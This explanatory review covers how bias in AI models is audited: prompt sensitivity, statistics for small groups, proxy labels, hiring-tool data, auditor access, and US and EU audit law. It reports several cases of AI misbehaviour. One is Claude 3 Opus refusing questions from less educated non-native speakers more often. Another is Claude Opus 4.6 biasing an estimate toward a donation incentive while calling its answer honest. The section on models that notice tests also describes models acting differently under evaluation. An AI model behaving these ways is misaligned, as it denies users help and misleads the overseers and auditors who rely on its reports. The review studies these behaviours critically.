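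An association score is a reasonable early warning for a search tool that uses CLIP's embeddings unchanged. If a system has had further training, an auditor has to test the system itself, since adaptation can also add a disparity, as pruning did for Black speakers. The risk that bias carries over probably depends on how much training data the developer adds. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier research on image models in which bias from pretraining persisted only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. A small company that adapts a public model with a few hundred examples may therefore keep more of its bias than a large company that uses millions of examples.

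## How an audit's design can distort its result

Two careful auditors can test the same model for the same bias and reach opposite conclusions because they worded their prompts differently or used different labels for people's race. Such choices can cause errors in any of the designs described so far, whether the auditor measures accuracy, swaps names or compares embeddings.

### Prompt wording and the Fairness Card

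*Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by having it write about Christian and Muslim men and women working as chief executives, nurses, engineers and teachers. Each prompt asked for a profile of a job applicant, a story, an account of a workplace incident or a hiring memo. The researchers counted a reply as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, such as "submissive" or "radical".

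| Stereotyped replies (%) | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Story | 21.0 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Workplace incident | 4.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Hiring memo | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

An auditor who flags any rate of stereotyped replies above 5% would flag every group when the prompts ask for stories, and no group when they ask for hiring memos. (The paper's appendix gives the worst group's rate for memos as 0.5%, but its table shows that 0.5% is the lowest rate and 4.0% the highest.) The prompt type can also change which group fares worse. Muslim men got more stereotyped replies than Christian men with three of the prompt types, but fewer with applicant profiles.

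Chance can also affect the result, though the paper's evidence for this is thin. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of prompts with five random seeds, which set the model's random choices, the worst group's rate of flagged replies ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Each group had only 32 replies per seed, so that range is the difference between three flagged replies and four. In another test, a Mistral model guessed which of two people, Philippe or Elena, was the manager, after a hint about their hobbies. With one version of the hint, it chose Elena in 50% of replies and Philippe in 26% when randomness was low, but Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28% when randomness was higher. Elena's lead disappeared, which is reason enough to test more than one randomness setting. The researchers describe the change as a reversal, but Philippe led by only one reply out of 50.

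Wording also affects models' answers to questions about images. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) introduced GRAS, a test covering gender, race, age and skin tone. They showed five vision–language models 5,010 photographs of faces and asked whether each person had each of 100 personality traits, such as "honest" or "greedy". They worded each question five ways, including "Does the person look honest?" and "Can this person be described as honest?", and recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes".

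The probability of a "Yes" answer differed significantly between wordings. Malik and colleagues conclude that wording affects the measurement of bias, but their test doesn't quite show this, because a wording could raise that probability by the same amount for every group and leave the gaps between groups unchanged. The difference is still a good reason to try several wordings.

The format of the answer can affect an audit's result as much as the question does. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) counts ten interchangeable ways of displaying a list of answer choices. To avoid picking one arbitrarily, it omits the list and asks the model to explain its reasons before answering. But asking for reasons first can also change the result, as it did for GPT-4o on African American English.

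Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a fairness result should attach a Fairness Card, a standard record of how they obtained it. The card records the exact model version and whether the auditor tested the bare model or the finished product with its safety filters. It also lists the harms and groups the audit covers, how the auditor assigned people to groups, the prompts and their paraphrases, the randomness settings, the scoring method and the passing threshold. For commercial products, it also covers the developer's attempts to reduce bias and plans to monitor the product after release.

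The card must also report refusals for each group. Auditors often discard refusals as missing data, which can hide the harm they are looking for. An audit that did this would have missed Claude 3 Opus's pattern of refusing questions from less educated non-native speakers.

One objection to a standard form is that it encourages box-ticking and makes a weak audit look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues answer that the card standardises disclosure, not the definition of fairness, though they accept that a company could still choose flattering prompts. Readers could see from the card that an audit used only hiring memos, but not whether the auditor had also tried stories and left out the results. Auditors can address this by publishing their prompts before the test and reporting the results for every type of prompt.

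### Small groups

Good prompts don't help much if a group is too small. If a model is right on a share $p$ of a group's $n$ images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The most narrowly defined groups in FHIBE, Sony's set of photographs collected with consent, range from 1 image to 1,129, with a median of nine. If a model is 90% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 10 percentage points with nine images and 1 point with 900.

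Comparing the best-scoring group with the worst can exaggerate differences in accuracy when each group has few images. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every group, and an auditor tests 100 groups with nine images each. By chance, about 39 groups would get a perfect score and about five would score 67% or less. The measured gap would be at least 33 points even though the true gap is zero. To check such a result, the auditor can collect new images of the worst-scoring group and measure its accuracy again.

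The cost of using several images of the same person can be estimated. If each person supplies $m$ images, and the results for any two images of the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. FHIBE has about six images for each person who submitted pictures of themselves. With a correlation of 0.5, 900 such images would be worth about 257. This is why it makes sense to set a minimum number of people per group, as Xiang and colleagues did, and not just a minimum number of images.

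Small samples also make it easy to mistake "no significant gap" for "no gap". Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 images wrong in one group and 16 of 100 in another, with every image showing a different person. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15, so it is not statistically significant. But the data fit a true gap of 12 points about as well as a true gap of zero. To claim that a gap is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test like the one Vohra and Ravikiran used.

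### Many comparisons

Testing many groups creates false alarms. FHIBE's 1,234 groups form 760,761 pairs. If a model treated everyone alike, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still flag about 38,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction, which Xiang and colleagues used, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. Comparing 50 groups with one another takes 1,225 tests, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00004. The Benjamini–Hochberg method described earlier is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Auditors can also run fewer tests by choosing the few most important comparisons beforehand and testing only those.

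The GRAS score shows what can happen without a correction. For each trait $w$, attribute $a$ (such as race) and wording $T$, the test produces a p-value $p_{awT}$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{a}\sum_{w}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{T}\,p_{awT}\le 0.05\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the average number of traits, out of 100, for which at least one of the five wordings gives a significant difference between groups. Malik and colleagues describe 0 as the ideal score, but an unbiased model would rarely get it. If the five tests for a trait were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, so an unbiased model would score about 23. The five wordings are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but not below 5.

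All five models scored between 98 and 100, far more than chance could explain. The scores don't show how large the differences are, because with so many photographs even a small difference can be statistically significant. They are also so close together that they barely distinguish the models. As in FairLens, differences in facial expression might explain some of the results.

### Getting more from each query

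An auditor who pays for every query may not be able to afford a large sample. *Audit Me If You Can* presents BAFA, a method that estimates the difference in AUROC between two groups and chooses queries so that the estimate becomes precise with fewer of them. It needs a pool of texts for which the auditor already knows the right answers and the groups.

BAFA first sends the audited model a small, varied sample of texts. It then trains two small stand-in models that reproduce the scores collected so far within a tolerance, one with the largest group gap compatible with those scores and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two gaps. Next, BAFA sends the audited model the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the interval is narrow enough.

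In a test on a hate-speech classifier, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 of its true value. Ordinary stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within each group, needed 5,956, about 41 times as many, though its 95% interval was wide, from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The researchers had also deliberately given the classifier a large gap of about 0.14.

A more realistic test had GPT-4.1-mini identify people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 1,748. But the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide much of the gap. To get within 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling 212, but an auditor could meet that target without any queries by guessing that the gap was zero.

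The method's intervals are also less reliable when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model. They contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeatedly training the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power, so an auditor may spend less on queries but more on hardware.

### Self-reported, guessed and inferred groups

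An auditor often doesn't know which group people belong to and has to infer it. Random mistakes in these labels make groups look more alike, but mistakes related to the outcome can exaggerate a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in the same data. They studied car insurance, not a foundation model, but the arithmetic applies to any audit that infers people's groups.

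One study used the records of about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had stated their own race, and assigned each voter the average insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. It then used a program to infer each voter's race from their first name, surname and area. About 74% of the people the program labelled Black were Black, and 22% were white. The program also labelled 32% of Black voters white.

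Each inferred group is therefore a mixture. If $n_{k \to j}$ people from group $k$ receive the label $j$, and group $k$ really pays $\beta_k$ more than white people on average, then mislabelling alone gives inferred group $j$ an average difference of

$$\tilde\beta_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\sum_k n_{k \to j}}$$

By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. After mixing, premiums are $2.08 above that same white baseline for people labelled Black and $0.37 above it for people labelled white, so the gap shrinks to $1.71.

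But when the researchers compared the actual premiums of the inferred groups, the gap grew to $3.42. The program infers race partly from where people live, and premiums also depend on location. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled "Black" and may also face a higher premium, so the inferred label partly reflects the neighbourhood. Adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment lowered both gaps, but the gap based on inferred race was still larger, at $2.27 compared with $1.74. Location may matter more than usual here, because people of the same age and gender in the same area all had the same premium.

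Dim lighting in a photograph might lead an annotator to judge someone's skin as darker than it is, and might also cause the model to make a mistake. The measured gap by skin tone would then include some of the effect of lighting. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) likewise warns that a weak proxy for group membership can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

Self-reports avoid this problem but have other errors. After removing suspicious images from FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 (3.5%). They removed those 14, but some of the people they didn't check may also have been impostors.

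The right label also depends on the question. Other people's judgements of a photograph may be better for testing whether a model reacts to how people look, since the model is also given only the photograph, while people's own descriptions of themselves are better for testing whether their community gets worse service. FHIBE partly allows for both, because Xiang and colleagues had people report their natural skin tone and, separately, how it appeared in each picture.

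When only inferred labels are available, an auditor can ask a random sample of people to describe themselves and use their answers to estimate the labeling program's mistakes. Without such a sample, the auditor may have to report the gap as a range. According to Xin and colleagues, Kallus and colleagues (2022) showed that an auditor generally can't determine the exact size of a gap from inferred labels. Labels for the correct answer need similar care. In the chest X-ray audits, better disease labels narrowed the measured gaps.

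### Whether a test measures the harm it names

A precise audit with accurate labels can still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. The keyword list in the Qwen test, for example, includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", so a story counts as stereotyped if a teacher walks into a quiet classroom. The test misses a story in which a Muslim woman needs her husband's permission to work, unless the story also contains one of the 12 words on the list. The stories were also longer than the other replies, which gave these words more chances to appear, so part of the high rate for stories may come from ordinary description. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that the list can't detect implied stereotypes.

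Many older benchmarks compare pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention and measure which one a language model finds more likely. According to *Audit Me If You Can*, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* that such benchmarks often confuse different notions of bias and obscure concrete harms to groups. For example, a model might find "My Italian neighbour loves opera" more likely than "My Danish neighbour loves opera". That is a stereotype, but it is hard to say whom it harms, and a score that counts it the same as a stereotype about crime is hard to interpret. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that many widely used benchmarks still represent groups unevenly or contain flaws from the way people labelled them.

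Auditors who treat a bias test as a measurement in the social-science sense first define the harm, then check the score against other evidence of that harm. OpenAI did some of this when it compared GPT-4o's judgements of stereotypes with people's. Auditors can also check whether a score predicts what happens when a system is used. Association scores did so for image search but not for systems with further training.

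*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on realistic tasks in nine fields and gives more weight in its score to fields where bias could do severe damage, so a biased decision about surgery counts for more than a biased summary. Among the eight models tested, those that reason before answering did better in medical decision support but worse in education. A single weighted score could hide such differences, and others may dispute the value judgements behind the weights, so it is best to publish the results for each field as well.

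A rough test can still help a developer compare versions of a model. If it overstates bias by about the same amount every time, the error largely cancels out. A keyword list that wrongly flags "quiet", for example, can still show that a new version produces far more flagged stories than the old one. The comparison fails if the error changes between versions. A new version that simply wrote longer stories would look more biased on the keyword test. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) makes the related argument that a score of 0.85 is less informative than a rank in the top tenth of a representative set of models. A good rank doesn't show that a model is safe to use, though, since every model in the set could be badly biased.

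### Models that notice the test

An audit's error could also change if newer models recognise tests more often and behave differently when they do. This was already a concern in hiring audits, because models tended to rank applications as ties when only the names differed. Research on another kind of bias gives some indirect evidence of how much this matters.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied bias that comes from a model's own values, not bias between groups of people. In one test, they asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause. In one example, where that donation required an estimate under 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. Its reasoning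 had also described the donation as an attempt to manipulate the answer, but this did not prevent the bias.

A reminder to be fair did help in another of their tests. Coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were attributed to different ones, and they gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

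If noticing a bias test works like such a reminder for some models, a low bias score on an obvious test is weak evidence that those models treat people equally in ordinary use. If the score falls from one version to the next, the model may have become fairer, or just better at spotting the test.

It is hard to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, but that the measured rate depends on the method. To test this ability, a researcher also has to show the model examples of ordinary use. The choice of model used to write those examples accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results and could change how models ranked. A question that worked well for getting one model to identify tests could do little better than chance with another.

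Auditors can use the benchmark to check how recognisable their own test is, if they build it with compatible software. They can also use real requests from users, as OpenAI did in its study of ChatGPT, or run the same prompts with and without a sentence saying that the prompts are a test. If the sentence narrows the gap between groups, the original score probably depends on the model not recognising the test. If the gap stays the same, either recognising the test makes no difference or the model had already recognised it without the sentence.

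## Deployed systems, auditors' access and the law

Auditors can avoid the problem of models recognising a test by studying records of a system's past decisions about real people. Unlike invented applications, these records also show who applied for a job or a loan. But companies rarely release them. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

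Pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 counted as recommended. Because these classifiers are not foundation models, the audit results can't show how fairly a language model would screen résumés. But the same decisions looked fair or unfair depending on how the researchers counted them, which could happen in an audit of any model.

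### The four-fifths rule

Let $s_g$ be the share of applicants from group $g$ whom an employer or its software selects, and $s_{\text{top}}$ the share for the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio of group $g$ is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{top}}}$$

Under US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant, which they tested with

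$$z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\text{SE}} \qquad \text{SE}^2 = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_g}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, $\hat p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined, $n_g$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers of applicants, and $z$ has to be at least 1.96. If an employer selects 60 of 100 people from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.67 and $z$ is 2.8, so the result counts as adverse impact. With 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, the ratio is the same but $z$ is only 0.9, which is below the threshold.

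A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. The rule is also lenient when selection rates are high. Rates of 95% and 77% give a ratio of 0.81, although the second group is rejected 4.6 times as often.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose the same vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
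|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Second job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each type of job, but the figures pooled across jobs look equal.

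Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. For example, one job might have a selection rate of 80% for every group, and another a rate of 20%. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the first job and the other 20 apply for the second, while group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B. The ratio is 0.47, although the two groups have equal selection rates within each job.

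An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers pooled all applications and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data but found disparities when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate (%) | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5 | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6 |
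| Asian | 53.3 | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3 |
| Hispanic | 56.8 | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8 |
| White | 58.3 | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5 |

The exact figure for Black applicants is 10.62%, or 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. The percentages include a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the large number of tests. Without it, the figures would be 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. Stanford HAI's summary rounds the first figure to 26% and gives it as a share of applicants instead of applications. If pymetrics had recommended every group at the top group's rate for these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the screening. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring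 Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these as applications from "qualified" candidates, but the study didn't measure qualifications. It also didn't compare pymetrics with the employers' previous methods, so it doesn't support Stanford HAI's statement that such tools increase racial bias.

Comparing each group with the best one can exaggerate gaps by chance, but the same method found adverse impact against white applicants in only 0.5% of positions, so chance probably explains little of the 10.6%. Missing data are a bigger concern, since about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect they undercounted the affected positions and applicants, which seems right for the totals. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

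The company had tried to remove such disparities before using its models. In a study that pymetrics funded, researchers examined seven of the models and confirmed that training included a constraint against adverse impact. A model can pass a test for adverse impact and still produce a disparity later, perhaps because the applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the test data.

### Rejection by every employer

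An audit of one employer also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more overlap in rejections than chance would predict. This is partly because 42 models served more than one company and pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days.

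The researchers contrast this with a 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections overlapped about as much as independent decisions would. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the overlap in real applicants' rejections comes from employers sharing a vendor.

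Because the models produce the same output for the same input, pymetrics could also run 939 applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. An outsider could not have done this without the company's help, since it requires both the models and the applicants' stored game results.

### What each level of access permits

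Most auditors of commercial foundation models can only send inputs and read outputs. Deeper access permits further kinds of audit.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The model's answers | Accuracy tests, paired-input experiments and audits of free-form output | Gender Shades |
| Probabilities | How likely the model was to give each answer | Detect shifts too small to change the answer | Adjectives linked to African American English |
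| Weights (white-box) | The model itself, including its embeddings | Calculate association scores, or prune and fine-tune the model | Pruning of a speech system built on Whisper |
| Training data | The images, text or sound the model learned from | Count who appears and in what context | Crime words in LAION-400M captions |
| Usage records | Real inputs and outputs | Observe the system in use | The pymetrics study |

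These levels of access don't simply build on one another. A developer can publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret, and a hospital may have records of a model's errors but not its weights.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give several reasons why auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess where problems lie. They also can't examine a product's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses more questions from one group, for example, auditors may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether the model or a separate safety filter is responsible. A model's own explanation is little help, because it often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. In the triage experiment described earlier, no explanation mentioned race, even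 when the patient's race had changed the decision.

Casper and colleagues also describe a test for whether a language model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal representations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of neutral answers. The same test could be used for race or gender, but a classifier that succeeds would be only weak evidence of bias, since a model's embeddings can contain a patient's race without its diagnoses depending on it.

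Much of the case for giving auditors access beyond a model's outputs concerns rare failures, such as an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. Someone with the weights can calculate how changes to an input would affect the output, and so find these inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error. A bias audit more often measures an average difference between groups, which usually requires only a large, representative sample of outputs. Weights and training data matter more when the auditor wants to know what caused the difference or how a developer could fix it.

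*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have deeper access in addition to outputs.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers may object that an auditor with deeper access could leak a model worth billions of dollars or reveal how they built it. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

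Researchers have proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for giving auditors access to confidential models and data. Auditors could run their analyses remotely on a model that stays on the developer's servers. They could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could follow those for financial auditors, who routinely see confidential information.

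Remote access is the least settled option. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, so the developer would need a way to dispute particular requests, and someone would have to rule on those disputes. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that building a system that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Their comparison of auditors with employees is more persuasive, because developers already trust their staff with secrets even though competitors regularly recruit those staff.

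A bias audit may not need the full model. To calculate association scores, for example, an auditor needs only the embeddings of a chosen set of images and words, which a developer could supply without releasing any weights. With usage records, privacy is also a concern, because they contain users' private information as well as the company's. Bommasani and colleagues worked under a non-disclosure agreement that barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing their findings. They worry that those findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires such access for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

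### Evidence pooled from users

Auditors who see only a model's outputs also have to trust that the provider treats them like other users. A provider that could recognise an audit might give the auditors different answers, and the results would then be a poor guide to the service ordinary users get. One proposed check is to collect evidence from organisations that already use the model for their own purposes.

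Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, describe a way for hospitals, employers or civil-society groups to do this without sharing private records. Each participant $i$ sends its own cases to the model and shares four counts: its cases from two groups, $A_i$ and $B_i$, and the number in each that got a positive decision, $a_i$ and $b_i$. With $N$ participants, the combined gap in positive decisions is

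$$\frac{a_1 + \dots + a_N}{A_1 + \dots + A_N} - \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_N}{B_1 + \dots + B_N}$$

A participant who secretly works for the provider could submit false counts. In a simulation with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. The proposed defence compares each participant's new counts with that participant's earlier ones and gives less weight to counts that don't fit. With this defence, no model with a large or moderate gap passed as fair, even when 49% of participants were dishonest. Models with gaps close to the acceptable limit remained hard to judge.

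The method assumes that the provider can't tell audit questions from ordinary ones, and that dishonest participants don't coordinate. Its combined total can also hide the kind of disparity that Bommasani and colleagues found. If two employers submitted the counts from the two jobs in the earlier example, the combined gap would be zero. Participants with enough cases should therefore also publish their own results.

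### What developers publish

Developers have every level of access to their own models, so their reports could be the most informative audits. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that developers mostly evaluated private models themselves and disclosed the methods and results selectively. The more recent reports described earlier still omit a lot. OpenAI's fairness test for GPT-5.6 doesn't cover race, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 averages accuracy over 42 languages. Meta's figures for DINOv3 are more useful because they give accuracy by income and region, so readers can calculate the gaps. None of these figures covers intersectional groups.

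An outsider can repeat part of OpenAI's test by sending ChatGPT the same request under different names. But checking the factor of ten that OpenAI uses to estimate everyday bias requires a representative sample of real conversations. OpenAI used such a sample in its earlier study of ChatGPT, but few outside auditors could obtain one.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has one of the few laws that explicitly require a bias audit. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The audit must compare outcomes at least by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set an impact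 ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each group score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to group A. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the shares are equal, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, nobody from group B gets an interview.

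The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers before calculating the ratios. This method concealed the disparities at pymetrics, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately.

Compliance appears to have been poor. Gaebler and colleagues report that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A missing audit could therefore mean that an employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that nobody could verify what employers did disclose.

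In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, and its helpline correctly routed 3 of 12 test calls.

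A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants often don't know that an employer has used an AI tool, according to the Comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants whose employer disclosed nothing have the most reason to complain, but they are the least likely to find out that a tool was used.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the responsible department to enforce its rules more aggressively under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

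### Other state laws

Illinois, California and Colorado have relied more on duties not to discriminate than on published audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

California's existing anti-discrimination law applies to automated hiring, and an employer can't avoid liability by blaming the software. State regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. They also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to audit but doesn't require them to publish anything. In July 2026, legislators were considering bills that would add duties to test systems and disclose information about them.

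In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader act, Senate Bill 24-205, which covers decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required most users to assess a system's impact every year. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time for further changes.

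### Federal policy on disparate impact

US federal law has no general audit requirement like New York City's, but it has long given employers a reason to check their results for disparities between groups. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, workers can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes one group even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, and the worker can respond by showing a less discriminatory alternative.

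The Trump administration has been withdrawing federal support for disparate impact rules in employment. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to consider race. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also presume that practices such as aptitude tests are job-related. Under that reading, a low impact ratio from a screening model would be much weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination.

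The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them too. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In December 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that made companies report the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Bommasani and colleagues had hoped that agencies would build on such reports to monitor the effects of hiring algorithms.

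Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, and a Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions still cover AI screening tools. Workers can still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government. Auditors can also keep using the four-fifths ratio as a statistic, whatever its official status.

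### The EU AI Act and foundation models

The EU AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, check training data for possible biases and keep records. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Gaebler and colleagues note that the quality management the Act requires seems to be a kind of audit. Unlike New York City's law, the Act doesn't make employers publish impact ratios.

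The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for most foundation models, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The rules do not require developers to publish error rates by group.

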